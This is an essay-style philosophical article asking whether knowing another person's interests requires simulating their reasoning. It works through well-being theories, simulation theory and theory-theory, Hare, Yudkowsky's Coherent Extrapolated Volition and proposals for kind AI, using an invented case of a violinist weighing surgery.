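# Simulating another mind in order to know its interests: the argument, and the limits for humans and AI

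## What it means to know and to simulate another person's interests

People often judge what is good for others. Parents do it for children, doctors for unconscious patients, and friends for each other. A person's interests are what is good for that person, which may differ from what the person asks for or chooses. According to one argument, except in easy cases, nobody can know another person's interests without modelling that person closely enough to reproduce their reasoning. If this claim, called the simulation requirement, is true, humans may be unable to know each other's interests in most cases, and an AI system could know them only if it were capable enough to run the model. The argument draws on the theory of well-being, which concerns what makes a life good for the person living it, and on accounts in the philosophy of mind of how people understand other minds.

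An invented case helps to distinguish the ideas involved. Surgeons tell a 41-year-old violinist that she has a tumour wrapped around the nerves of her left arm. Removing it would probably save her life, but they would have to cut the nerves that move her fingers, so she would never play again. If she refuses, she will probably die within two years, though she could play for most of that time. She has played since she was five, has never held another job, and has a nine-year-old daughter. She has a week to decide and is leaning towards refusing.

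### Four things an observer might know

Suppose her sister tells the surgeons, "I know her." She could mean at least four things.

The sister could mean that she knows whether the violinist will choose to sign the consent form. She could predict this correctly without understanding much, for example if the violinist has always followed their father's advice and he advises against signing.

She could mean that she knows what the violinist wants. Choices are poor evidence of wants when the chooser has a fact wrong. In an example from LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a page on a proposal for what an advanced AI should aim at, Fred wants a diamond and picks box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and hands him box A respects his decision without giving him what he wants. It also matters why somebody wants a thing. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2016)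 imagines a woman who wants snow in the mountains only because she plans to ski there. If she has to cancel the trip, the snow does her no good. Similarly, it matters whether the violinist wants to keep playing for its own sake or mostly because it pays the rent.

Or the sister could mean that she knows what the violinist would want if she were informed. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, describes a thirsty person who stops wanting a drink on learning that the glass holds poison. Information can also create a want. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it on tasting it. Fred and the thirsty drinker each lack a single fact that any bystander could supply. The violinist can look up survival rates, but not what it would be like to be a former violinist at fifty, and her decision seems to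 depend on that.

Finally, the sister could mean that she knows what is good for the violinist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry separates this "good for" from other kinds of value. For example, the serenity of a Vermeer is good, but it is not good for the painting. Likewise, the violinist's survival would be good for her daughter, and two more years of her playing might be good for music, but neither fact by itself shows what is good for the violinist. Philosophers also disagree about whether the order of the good in a life matters as well as the total, so that a life that improves is better than one that declines but has the same total. This disagreement bears directly on the violinist's choice between dying near the height of her powers and living for decades after losing them.

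### What would make the operation good for her

Theories of well-being disagree about whether what a person would want if she were informed is the same as what is good for her. They also differ in how much weight they give to her own reasoning.

Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by their duration and intensity. J.S. Mill added quality, holding that some pleasures are by nature worth more than any amount of others. Playing Brahms might be one of them. If hedonists are right, an observer needs to know how each of the two futures would feel to her. Her own judgment of which is better is useful evidence, but she could think carefully and still be wrong about how she would feel.

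On the desire theory, her life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, and stronger desires count for more. What she wants only has to happen, even if she never feels satisfied or hears about it. The crudest version counts only present desires, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a boy who is holding a gun to his head and wants to pull the trigger to get back at his mother for forbidding him to go to a nightclub. Desire theorists therefore usually consider the whole life, either by adding up all the satisfactions in it or by giving priority to the person's desires about her life as a whole. These two methods can give different answers for the violinist, who might satisfy far more desires by living another forty years and still prefer the shorter life. With either method, an observer has to know her desires. She may have reasoned a lot to form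 them, but she has already done that reasoning and can report the result.

Even desires about a whole life can rest on ignorance, though. The same entry describes a young monk, raised in a monastery, who could leave to work as a cook or a gardener but stays because he has no conception of either life. Cases like his have led many philosophers to the full-information account, on which a person's good is what they would want for themselves if fully informed and reasoning well. Sobel traces the idea to Mill and counts Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt, John Rawls and Peter Railton among those who developed or endorsed it. Sidgwick supposed that the chooser had a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting each thing would be like. Rawls supposed that she also reflected carefully, reviewing her possible plans of life in the light of all the relevant facts.

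A fully informed violinist might choose the operation purely for her daughter's sake, and that choice need not show that the operation is good for her. Full-information theorists therefore usually count only some of her informed preferences, though Sobel concedes that they have had trouble saying which. The informed violinist might also have learned to love teaching, while the woman in the hospital would hate it, so many versions of the theory consider what the informed self would want for the actual self. Norlin (1995), reviewing the philosopher Connie Rosati's article *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls this informed self an "Ideal Advisor". Rosati and others doubt that the adviser can do the job. But if the account is correct, the conclusions that the violinist's own reasoning would reach determine what is good for her.

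Objective-list theorists think that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person whether or not she wants them. An observer who accepted such a list could learn a good deal about her interests just by looking at what each future contains, for example music in one and years with her daughter in the other. Her reasoning can still matter, though. Some philosophers put autonomy on the list, meaning living one's own life in an informed and reflective way. Others hold a hybrid view, on which the goods on the list benefit her only if she enjoys or wants them or, in one version, only if she would favour them if she were rational and informed.

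On the full-information account, as Sobel's subjectivists hold it, the right sort of desire makes it true that a thing is good for the violinist. This is easily confused with the weaker and much more popular thought that careful reflection is a good way to find out what is good for you. Sobel quotes, in order to answer it, an analogy from the philosopher David Enoch that shows the difference. It makes sense to check the battery in a watch because the time of day does not depend on the watch. If the violinist's reflection is like a watch, it tracks her good, and some other method might track it just as well. If the subjectivists are right, her good depends on the desire itself, so no other method could take its place.

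### How closely an observer can model her

The loosest model is a rule of thumb, such as that most parents of young children choose to live. It uses only the fact that the violinist is a parent. A statistical forecast uses more information, such as her age, her past decisions, the choices of similar patients, or twenty years of her letters. Both are predictive models, a term that covers anything that forecasts what a person will say or do. Such a model can be very accurate without reproducing the person's reasoning.

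The sister would probably imagine herself in the violinist's place instead. Simulation theorists in the philosophy of mind think that people understand each other largely in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) explains the process with a game of chess. To work out her opponent's next move, a player pretends to have the opponent's beliefs and goals, feeds them into her own decision-making, and attributes the resulting decision to the opponent. Her decision-making runs "off-line", meaning she does not act on the result. The rival view, the theory-theory, is that people rely on a tacit body of knowledge about how minds work.

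Stich and Nichols, in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, discuss a comparison that the philosopher Jane Heal takes up. Engineers who are convinced that a model aircraft behaves like a full-sized one of the same shape can test the model in a wind tunnel and use the measurements to predict how the real aircraft will fly. The sister is like the model aircraft. She doesn't need the theory, but her result is only as good as her resemblance to the violinist, and she may never have cared about anything the way the violinist cares about playing.

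Two closer kinds of model remain. One reproduces the steps of the violinist's reasoning, and the other copies the processes in her brain. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a mental capacity, and they fit here fairly well: the task the mind performs, the steps by which it performs the task, and the physical machinery that carries out the steps. A perfect forecaster would match the violinist at the level of the task, since it would return her answer to every question by whatever means. A reasoning model would also match her steps, weighing what she weighs and getting stuck where she gets stuck. A brain copy would match the machinery too, perhaps neuron by neuron.

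In this requirement, simulating another person means running a process that goes through the steps of their reasoning, rather than only predicting its result. A reasoning model and a working brain copy both count as simulation, and the sister's imagining counts to the extent that her steps match the violinist's.

Simulation theorists often use the word more strictly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition of mental simulation requires the simulated state to resemble the original and to come from reusing the same type of cognitive mechanism, meaning a physical structure such as a part of the brain. In its example, Rosanna-the-Super-Reasoner forms an image of a yellow banana by reasoning from her detailed knowledge of vision, without using her visual system. If reuse is necessary, she is not simulating somebody who sees a banana, and a computer program could not simulate the violinist,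 however faithfully it followed her thoughts. Heal proposes a more abstract definition that leaves mechanisms out. The simulation requirement needs something like hers, because the strict definition would exclude AI regardless of its capabilities.

### The argument in steps

For the violinist, the argument runs:

1. What is good for her depends on what she would conclude on reflection, fully informed and reasoning well.
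2. What she would conclude depends on the details of her reasoning.
3. No shortcut yields that conclusion without going through those details.
4. So anyone who is to know what is good for her must run her reasoning.

The conclusion does seem to follow, as long as a lucky guess does not count as knowing.

Hedonists and objective-list theorists can reject premise 1, as can anyone who thinks that her reflection only tracks her good without determining it. Other philosophers challenge the premise because they doubt that even a perfect simulation would reveal her interests. There may be no single conclusion she would reach, or her conclusion might have no authority over the person she is now.

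Premise 2 explains why the requirement has an exception for easy cases. Almost any way of reasoning leads to not drinking the poison, so an observer can ignore the details of how this particular drinker thinks. If the surgeons could spare the nerves, the violinist's case would be nearly as easy. It is an open question how many real decisions are like that and how many depend on the peculiarities of one person's thinking.

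Most of the evidence about prediction bears on premise 3. A friend or a statistical model that reliably arrived at her reflective conclusion without retracing her thinking would be the kind of shortcut that the premise rules out. Asking her is a borderline case, since she does the thinking and the observer listens. This works if she can reach, within a week, the conclusion she would have reached with full information.

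Whether the requirement is true is a separate question from whether anyone can meet it. The online post *more on predicting agents* lists two things a predictor needs: observations of the agent and the capacity to model it with sufficient accuracy. Somebody has to decide how much accuracy is sufficient. The disputes over how well humans imagine each other, and over how much data and computation an AI would need, are about where to set that threshold and who could meet it.

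Knowing her interests would not by itself give a judge permission to act on them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications, so someone can believe both that the violinist is mistaken about her own good and that nobody may overrule her. Suppose a model of her reasoning supports the operation, but she reads its output and still refuses. Her surgeons would have to decide whether the model or the patient was mistaken, and what they may do if they think it was the patient.

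## The case that judging someone's interests requires simulating them

In moral philosophy, the claim closest to the simulation requirement is probably R. M. Hare's, in *Moral Thinking* (1981). Hare wrote that he could not know other people's suffering and preferences without "having equal motivations with regard to what should happen to me" if he were in their places (quoted in Rabinowicz 2009, *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*). The philosopher Jane Heal has defended a similar claim about knowing what other people will think. Both held that one person cannot know certain things about another without going through something like the other's state of mind, though neither claim is about interests in particular. Other writers support the requirement without asserting it, because they describe simulation as something people usually do or as a way to make an AI helpful.

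### Taking on another person's preferences

Hare thought that a moral judgment about one situation applies to every situation exactly like it, including those in which the people involved have changed places. Anyone about to do something to another person therefore has to ask what it would be like to be that person. In Hare's example, a driver wants to move somebody else's bicycle to park his car. When he imagines being the cyclist, he has to take on the cyclist's body, character, beliefs and desires as well as his circumstances. Rabinowicz remarks that this means imagining "not just the shoes but also what they are sitting on". If the cyclist mildly dislikes anyone moving his bicycle, a driver who fully knows this will come to dislike it equally mildly for the imagined case in which he is the cyclist.

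The philosopher Allan Gibbard called the principle behind this Conditional Reflection. Under this principle, a person who fully knows what she would prefer in a hypothetical case must now have a preference about that case, with the same direction and strength. Hare thought this followed from the meaning of "I", because to think of the cyclist as "I" is already to care about what he wants.

Suppose the violinist's sister says, "I know how much playing means to her, but if I were her I'd have the operation." On Hare's view, she doesn't fully know how much it means, because she has imagined herself in the hospital bed with her own moderate liking for music. If she had imagined being the violinist, with thirty-six years of playing behind her, she would recoil from the operation as strongly as the violinist does. This seems to describe a common mistake in giving advice accurately.

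The strength of a preference matters because Hare wanted to weigh preferences against each other. In Rabinowicz's illustration, a lecturer would like to cycle to a meeting, with strength 4, while two students waiting for him would like him to drive, with strengths 3 and 2. The students' preferences add up to 5, which outweighs his 4, so he should drive. Hare thought that the lecturer could reach this result by imagining himself as each student, acquiring their preferences, and balancing these against his own as if all three had been his from the start. Rabinowicz discusses a gap in this reasoning, which is that the preferences don't conflict, because they concern three different situations, one in which he is the lecturer and two in which he is a student.

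The philosopher Ingmar Persson proposed to fill the gap with a device from the economist John Harsanyi. The lecturer pretends to have an equal chance of being each of the three people and works out the expected value of cycling, which is (4 − 3 − 2)/3, or −1/3. Harsanyi's method requires the judge to imagine and compare how good it would be to occupy each position with the tastes of the person in it, rather than her own. Hare rejected the proposal because he did not want any pretence in his account of moral reasoning. But the dispute is about how to get from other people's preferences to a moral verdict, so it does not affect Hare's claim about what it takes to know those preferences.

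Harsanyi's comparison supports the simulation requirement in one way. People's choices show which of two things they prefer much better than they show how strongly they prefer it. Rabinowicz calls it highly contentious that anyone can measure these strengths on a common scale, but if someone can, imagining each position from the inside might be the only way to do it.

Hare's claim gives weaker support than it seems to, though, because under Conditional Reflection, knowing someone's preferences produces matching preferences in the knower. Suppose the violinist's sister learns exactly what the violinist wants, and how much, by reading her diary. On Hare's principle, the sister then acquires matching preferences for the case in which she is the violinist. Those preferences result from her knowledge, which she gained without going through any of the violinist's reasoning. A defender of Hare can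 say that a diary conveys only words, and that full knowledge includes knowing what the violinist's dread is like. That is plausible for suffering, but less so for a preference between two options, which people seem able to learn about by being told.

Preferences that the observer thinks are distorted also pose a problem. Rabinowicz points out that someone can know he would enjoy causing pain if he were a sadist without now wanting to cause pain in that case. He suggests that Conditional Reflection needs some qualification and may be a demand of rationality rather than a truth about the word "I". If the violinist is leaning towards refusal out of panic, her sister may need to represent the panic accurately without sharing the preference it produces.

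In any case, the sister would be matching the violinist's current preferences. Harsanyi thought that a person's good depended instead on what they rationally want, which he defined in 1982 as the preferences they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson, who posted as crazy88, quote this definition in an article on such accounts. If Harsanyi was right, the sister has to imagine being an informed and calm violinist who does not exist yet. Those preferences aren't recorded in any diary, so somebody has to work them out.

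### Thinking about what the other person is thinking about

Simulation theorists in the philosophy of mind have studied how people work out what others think and feel. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each published a founding paper in 1986, and Alvin Goldman followed in 1989, though Gordon traces the idea to David Hume and Adam Smith on sympathy. These theorists disagree considerably about how much people depend on simulation.

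Goldman treats the question as empirical. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his account, the sister would first imitate the violinist's state in herself, then identify that state by introspection, and then judge that the violinist is in it. Goldman holds that people often understand each other this way, but he declines to say how often. His view only modestly supports the claim that judging someone's interests requires simulating them, since people may often simulate others without needing to.

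Gordon thinks that introspection and judgment are mostly unnecessary. The sister could shift her point of view until "I" refers, in her imagination, to the violinist, much as an actor becomes a character. She would then already be representing the violinist's state of mind, even if she never thought "she is afraid". Gordon also argues that to see something as having a mind is to see it as another "I", whose place one could take in imagination. Someone with no capacity for simulation therefore couldn't represent anybody as having a mind. The encyclopedia entry questions how much follows from this, since such a person might still predict and explain behaviour with a theory of inner states, without thinking of them as the states of a subject. The argument also concerns only the capacity to simulate, so it doesn't show that one has to use that capacity every time.

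In *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, Heal (1994) makes the strongest claim of the three, which she thinks is true a priori. She suggests that the ability to think about people's thoughts is an extension of the ability to think about whatever those thoughts are about. To predict what the violinist will conclude about a life of teaching, an observer has to think about teaching. Heal rejects the picture behind the theory-theory, which treats bank rates and thoughts about bank rates as different subjects, like bank rates and babies. A person can know a lot about one such subject and nothing about the other, so on that picture knowing about bank rates would be no help in predicting what an economist will think about them.

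Heal later called this "co-cognition", meaning thinking about the same subject matter as the other person. She believes people need it mainly because of the problem of relevance. Suppose an observer has a list of ten thousand of the violinist's beliefs, and wants to know whether the violinist will decide that she could be happy as a teacher. Most of the beliefs have no bearing on this, but almost any of them could turn out to matter, such as that her own teacher stopped performing at forty, or that her daughter has asked for a cello. To pick out the right ones, a theory of minds would need to specify what bears on what for every question anybody might consider, so it would have to include most of what people know about everything. Heal concludes that no such theory could replace thinking about the question oneself. An observer who does think about it doesn't need the theory, because the relevant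 considerations tend to occur to her just as they occur to the violinist.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of how people might combine rules with simulation. If you know that Little Jimmy is happy every time he finds a dollar, and that he has just found one, you can infer that he is happy without simulating anything. But people easily recognise exceptions, such as Jimmy finding the dollar in the coat of his grandfather, who has just died. One could keep adding rules to cover such cases, but arguably people notice them by imagining Jimmy's situation and using common sense. If so, they use simulation to check whether the rule applies, even when they are unaware of doing it.

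Heal reserves simulation mainly for things that are rationally connected, such as beliefs, desires and actions. It would help us judge whether the violinist will see teaching as a reason to live, but it wouldn't help much in predicting how she will sleep after the operation or how quickly her grief will fade. So Heal's argument supports the simulation requirement if the violinist's reasoning determines what is good for her, but gives it little support if hedonists are right and what matters is how she will feel.

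Heal also raises a difficulty for the more mechanical idea of simulation, on which people take their own decision-making "off-line" and experiment with it. She imagines someone who can unhook her heart and use it to predict how other people's hearts behave. To find the heart rate of a man who has climbed three flights of stairs, she feeds her own heart the corresponding inputs and gets 120 beats a minute. Heal argues that this person would count as having a tacit theory of hearts, because each feature of her heart would affect her predictions as an axiom of a theory would. If so, the contrast between simulating and having a theory begins to disappear. This matters a lot for the philosophical debate, but it doesn't undermine the simulation requirement, which is only that some process go through the steps, whether or not that process counts as a theory.

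### How much of the reasoning an observer has to share

*Rethinking Co-Cognition* (Nichols and Stich, 1998) is the most direct attack on Heal's claim that thinking about others' thoughts requires co-cognition "in usual and central cases". Nichols and Stich object that the claim is vague because it leaves unclear what "requires" means, how much an observer has to know about the subject, and which cases are central.

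Nichols and Stich first correct Heal's account of why co-cognition works. Heal appealed to a minimal kind of rationality, on which people's thoughts follow the connections between things in the world. Nichols and Stich describe Pam and Sam, who share a thoroughly false religion. Pam can predict Sam's religious conclusions because she would draw the same ones from the beliefs they share, whether or not those beliefs are true. This seems right, and it makes the task harder for the violinist's sister, because she cannot rely on good sense alone to predict what the violinist will think.

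Nichols and Stich then introduce Jack, an atheist to whom Pam's religion is gibberish. Jack learns that, according to Pam, Sam's "kong" has been "debinating" him from a hostile "bekong", which is trying to undermine his "Clear", and that Sam's karma has been "prigilated". Jack cannot tell from this whether Pam thinks Sam will lose his Clear. Then somebody tells him four more of her beliefs. Together they imply that nobody debinates a person in Sam's condition, and that a hostile bekong succeeds when nobody debinates the person it is working against. Jack can now work out that Pam expects Sam to lose his Clear, even though he cannot think any of these thoughts himself. Nichols and Stich conclude that Jack only needed more information about what Pam believed and did not have to share her subject matter.

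The example refutes the claim that an observer must understand what the other person is thinking about. It is less damaging to the relevance argument, because Jack's informant told him exactly the beliefs that mattered and left out the thousands that didn't. Somebody had to select those beliefs, which Heal says no theory can do. Jack also makes the inference in much the way Pam would, so by the definition in the simulation requirement he is simulating a piece of her reasoning. If that is right, neither the violinist's sister nor a machine would need to love music to follow the violinist's thinking. But they would need to find out which of the violinist's beliefs bear on the decision, and the violinist may not be able to list them.

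Nichols and Stich accept the weakest reading of Heal's thesis and say that nobody has ever disagreed with it. Heal's wording allows for cases in which people manage without co-cognition. A version of the simulation requirement based on her argument should probably allow the same exceptions.

### What Fred would want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for an advanced AI, gives the example of Fred, who asks for box A when the diamond he wants is in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. He describes in several ways what would be wrong with giving Fred box A. Fred would be disappointed, and would look back and wish he had chosen differently. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" and named A only because he guessed the diamond was there. If he had known where it was, he would have asked for B.

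These all agree in Fred's case, and the Fred who knows about box B is so like the real one that people don't notice they have imagined a different person. Yudkowsky uses "extrapolation" to mean working out what a person would want after learning, reflecting or changing in stated ways. Extrapolation is much harder if Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers and the question is how to program a safe AI. He would need years of education, and he would have to answer moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask. Several possible Freds who had all learned enough would probably write different programs. Even so, some of Fred's present wishes apply. He would not want a machine to fill the solar system with paperclips, although he has never seen a paperclip.

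Yudkowsky offers three measures of how far an extrapolation can be trusted, but says they are ad hoc and he expects to replace them.

- **Spread** is the extent to which an extrapolated wish is unpredictable. Perhaps the most that anyone can say is that you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. The cause might be real randomness, missing facts, or a calculation that is too long to carry out.
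- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. If you got the banana you wouldn't want it, and if you didn't get it you would complain.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the wish to you as you are now, and how firm the steps leading to it were. At a short distance you would readily agree once you heard the explanation. At a medium distance you would need long education and argument, and afterwards the conclusion would seem obvious. At a long distance you would find the wish incomprehensible. The starting point, at zero distance, is your actual decision.

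The violinist's case could score badly on distance, spread and muddle. Correcting a misread survival rate would take her only a short distance, but the distance would be much greater if she could see the value of a life without playing only after living it for ten years. There would be spread if small events in the first year, such as getting one gifted pupil, decided whether she was glad to have had the operation. There would be muddle if she would regret either choice.

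Yudkowsky wanted an AI to be more cautious as these quantities increased. With too much spread and muddle it should not guess, and should leave the matter pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely. Distance should weaken a recommendation to do something much faster than it weakens a warning. If our unimaginably distant selves would probably attach huge value to cheesecake for reasons that we cannot understand, that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a fairly good reason not to let anyone destroy the cheesecake that exists. (He told human helpers to stay within the distance at which a friend would readily agree.)

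One of Yudkowsky's examples supports the simulation requirement better than the boxes do. Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. Yudkowsky supposes that we can look into Fred's mind, which he notes humans can't do, and see that Fred actually hates Steve and is rationalising. But Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. If his hatred diminished, he would be horrified by what he had planned. Yudkowsky concludes that, at a medium distance, the murder is not part of Fred's volition.

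An observer who modelled Fred's stated reason and one who modelled his hatred would both predict that he will attack Steve. Their models would differ only about what Fred would want if he calmed down. So a model can predict all of a person's choices and still be wrong about the person's reasons, and extrapolating what the person would want depends on those reasons.

Yudkowsky does not claim, however, that judging someone's interests requires simulating them. He says the AI might start from a complete readout of Fred's brain or an approximate model of his mind, and he describes what it does next only as "something complicated". He jokes that one could also replace Fred with a potted plant, interpret the waving of its leaves, and call that extrapolating Fred's volition.

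### Correcting the beliefs and running the decision again

He was more specific in a comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's article, which compares his proposal with full-information accounts. He wanted a procedure that a computer could carry out, or at least approximate. He wrote that it doesn't help to tell a chess programmer that the program should make good moves, even if you add that good moves are wise and well informed. The programmer needs a test for winning that a computer can apply. Given that test, a powerful enough computer could play perfect chess by searching through the possible moves, and people can start looking for approximations.

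For a person's wishes, the procedure in Yudkowsky's comment goes roughly as follows:

1. Observe the person and build a model that accurately predicts their decisions.
2. Within the model, separate what the person values for its own sake from what they believe about the world.
3. Replace the person's beliefs with true ones. In practice these would be the AI's beliefs, which Yudkowsky assumes are better.
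4. Run the model again and see what it decides.

In his example, a man is about to drink a glass of bleach that he thinks is water. A better model from step 1 predicts more confidently that he will drink it, and an AI that stopped there would hand him the glass. At step 2, the AI finds that he values water and believes the glass contains it. At step 3, it replaces this belief with the fact that the glass contains bleach. When the AI runs the model again, the model predicts that he will leave the glass alone and look for water elsewhere, so the AI should bring him water.

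Yudkowsky adds that one could let the model think for longer, or give it true beliefs about itself. He admits that an accurate model of a human would be very messy and that it would be hard to get coherent values out of it. The last step, as with the informed violinist, has to ask what the model would want for the actual person. In the article's example, a fully informed version of someone who wants to see a film has no wish to look up the start time, because it already knows it.

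The bleach example shows that predicting a person's choice is not enough for knowing what is good for them. It does not show that anyone needs to simulate the drinker, since this is an easy case, like the poisoned drink. But the procedure does require a model that represents the drinker's beliefs in a form someone can change. A model that linked circumstances directly to choices, without representing beliefs, might predict every choice correctly and still be useless at step 3. A model that represented beliefs and values separately would be enough for the bleach case, even if it combined them by a formula that no human follows.

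Muehlhauser and Williamson also point out that full-information theorists usually try to define what it is for something to be good for a person, so their accounts have to give a plausible answer in every case. Yudkowsky is offering an AI a way to find out, accurately enough, what is good for a person. His procedure is easier to defend because it can be useful without being perfect. But there may be other ways to find out, just as checking a watch is only one way to tell the time, and this limits how far his proposal can support the claim that simulation is required.

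### Caring about someone by simulating them

People may already do something like this for those they love. In *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* (2023), Kaj Sotala suggests that humans have an innate drive to see the preferences of people they care about fulfilled. He thinks one part of this drive simulates the other person to predict what they would want, and another makes their predicted satisfaction feel good in itself. Sotala has a friend who collects ball-jointed dolls. He has no particular interest in them, but when he hears that she has a new one, he imagines her enjoying it and this makes him happy. If she lost interest in dolls, he would want to know, so that he could keep wanting the right things for her.

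On this view, people already have to simulate each other in order to interact, and caring is a small addition to that simulation. When two people carry a table across a room, each usually takes the end that keeps the total walking distance short, and neither has to say anything. If one is a despot and the other his servant, both know that the despot gets the nearer end. The servant may hate the despot, but to avoid punishment he still has to simulate what the despot wants. Sotala infers that making a kind AI might be fairly easy, since an AI that follows instructions well already has to simulate humans and would need only the extra part that values the result.

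Sotala presents this as a hypothesis and supports it mostly with introspection and everyday cases. He also uses "simulation" broadly, comparing it to an imagined adviser on one's shoulder and to a language model continuing a piece of text. Either could be a predictive model that does not follow anyone's actual reasoning. The table example seems to require even less, perhaps just a rule about who takes which end. Sotala also mentions that some autistic people, who have had to build explicit models of what drives others, may understand them better than people who rely on intuition. If so, intuitive simulation is not the only way to understand someone.

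Sotala says that people who care still often predict wrongly, and that they sometimes override a young child's wishes because they assume the child will later be grateful. That assumption is an extrapolation that they could not get from simulating what the child wants now.

*We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines* (Hewson, 2024) sketches how one might train an AI along similar lines. A language model writes a reply in a conversation, writes the answer it expects from the other person, and then swaps the names so that it learns from the rewards the other person would have received. The method uses the model as a stand-in for the person and assumes that both find the same things rewarding. Hewson concedes that this assumption will be far from the truth. The sister made the same mistake when she imagined herself in the hospital bed with her own tastes.

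### Running the procedure on the violinist

The violinist's decision is a much better test of the requirement than the bleach case. Suppose she believes nobody in music would have any use for her if she couldn't play. She is wrong, because the conservatoire where she trained would be glad to have her teach. An observer wants to know whether she would still refuse the operation if she knew this.

A model of her past choices doesn't help much by itself, because she has never made a decision while believing that she could have a good career without playing. The observer has to add that belief and see what changes. It would change her expectations about money. It might also affect whether she still thinks of herself as a musician, or whether she could bear to listen to a pupil struggle with a piece she used to play well. Which of these effects are real, and how large they are, depends on her.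 A model that based them on musicians in general would show what a typical musician would conclude rather than what she would.

Heal's argument and Yudkowsky's procedure support each other. Yudkowsky's procedure is to change a belief and find out what follows from it for this person, and Heal gives a reason to think that no general theory can specify in advance what will follow. This is probably the strongest case for the simulation requirement. The Steve example adds to it. Suppose the violinist is terrified of surgery and talks about her playing because that sounds better. She would refuse this week for either reason. But news of a teaching job might change her mind if she fears an empty life, and would not if she fears the surgery. Someone who models her with the wrong reason will get the wrong answer when they rerun the model with the new belief, even if it has predicted her well until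 now.

Still, the observer could simply tell the violinist about the job, just as Fred's helper could open the boxes and let him look. She would then revise her beliefs and decide again, probably more faithfully than any model of her would. So an observer needs to simulate her reasoning only when nobody can correct her beliefs, for example because she is unconscious, there is no time, or nobody can tell her what she doesn't know.

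The last of these is the violinist's actual difficulty, since she can't look up what it would be like to be a former violinist at fifty. It is also a difficulty for the observer, because step 3 of the procedure assumes that the observer already has the true belief and only has to insert it. An AI has that belief in the bleach case, where it knows what is in the glass. But to know how the violinist would find life nine years after the operation, it might have to simulate those nine years, including the people she would meet and how she would change, a far larger task than rerunning one decision. Otherwise it would have to learn from musicians who have lost the use of a hand and can say what it was like, which would be evidence about her future without being a simulation of her.

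## The case that other ways of knowing are enough

A surgeon who removes a stranger's burst appendix knows that she is acting in his interest, even if he arrived unconscious and she has no idea how he thinks. Defenders of the simulation requirement call this an easy case. Their critics can answer that many cases are easy, because an observer can learn what is good for someone in at least four ways without reproducing any reasoning. The observer can know what is good for people in general, know how people in general think and feel, keep track of a few facts about the particular person, or ask him.

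### Goods that are good for anyone

The objective-list theory gives the simplest account of what the surgeon knows. If health is on the list, she only has to see that he is ill.

On this theory, a simulation could even mislead an observer. Rawls imagined a talented man whose aim in life is to count blades of grass. Suppose he is well informed, has thought hard about it, and still wants to count grass. An observer who reproduced his reasoning perfectly would conclude that he needs more grass to count. But if friendship is good for everyone, he needs friends, and an observer who ignored his reasoning might recognize that.

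The surgeon doesn't have to settle which theory of well-being is true before she operates. Heathwood points out that virtually everyone wants things like friendship and knowledge, which lets a desire theorist explain why these things look like objective goods. So a list of what nearly everyone wants is good evidence about a stranger's interests on either theory. The theories disagree only about a very unusual person who truly has no interest in friendship. Heathwood thinks it at least as plausible that friendship would do such a person no good as that it would help them. He connects this with Railton's principle that whatever is good for a person must be something they would find attractive to some degree, at least if they were rational and aware.

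A defender of the requirement can accept nearly all of this, because the violinist's difficulty is how to weigh years with her daughter against years of playing. Both of her options contain things on the list, but the list gives no way to compare them.

An objective-list theorist could add a rule for weighing the goods on the list against each other. If the rule were the same for everyone, a surgeon could in principle look up how many years of life a career in music is worth, which is hard to believe. If it differs between people, something about each person has to determine it. That might be something an observer can see from outside, such as the violinist's talent or her daughter's age. But it seems more plausible that it depends partly on how much each thing matters to her, and then the observer has to find out about her mind. The theorist could also say that neither option is better for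 her than the other. Nothing in her case rules this out, and if it is true, simulating her mind couldn't show which option is better either.

So the list is most useful when one option is at least as good as the other in every respect. If two options differed at random, one would be better on both of two goods half the time, but on all of six goods only about one time in 32. Real goods don't vary at random, though. Better health tends to improve most of the others, which is probably why medicine has so many easy cases.

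### General knowledge of people

People also know a lot about how others tend to think and feel, for example that grief usually fades and that tired people lose their tempers. The theory-theory holds that people understand each other mainly by applying such knowledge. Stich and Nichols (1995), in *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, count this knowledge as a theory whether it consists of laws like those in physics or of rules of thumb and typical cases, like what people know about cooking or good manners. If people do predict each other this way, and are usually right, they already know a good deal about each other's minds without simulating anyone.

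Stich and Nichols's best-known argument for this, in *Folk Psychology* (1992), is about mistakes. It starts with the model aircraft in the wind tunnel, which will stall when the real aircraft would, even if no engineer understands why. If people predicted each other by running their own decision-making off-line, their predictions should likewise reflect any quirk in human decision-making, whether or not the predictor had ever heard of it. Someone who relies on a theory will miss whatever quirks the theory leaves out. Stich and Nichols therefore looked at quirks that most people don't know about, to see whether people predict them anyway.

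In some experiments, most people fail to predict what others will do. In one, a seller of $1 lottery tickets handed some buyers a ticket and let others choose their own. On the morning of the lottery, he tried to buy the tickets back. Those he had handed a ticket asked for $1.96 on average, and those who had chosen asked for $8.67. Stich described the set-up to several large undergraduate classes, and almost nobody predicted this result. In another experiment, shoppers rated the quality of identical garments laid out in a row and strongly preferred those on the right. Few people predict this either, and nearly all the shoppers denied that position had influenced them.

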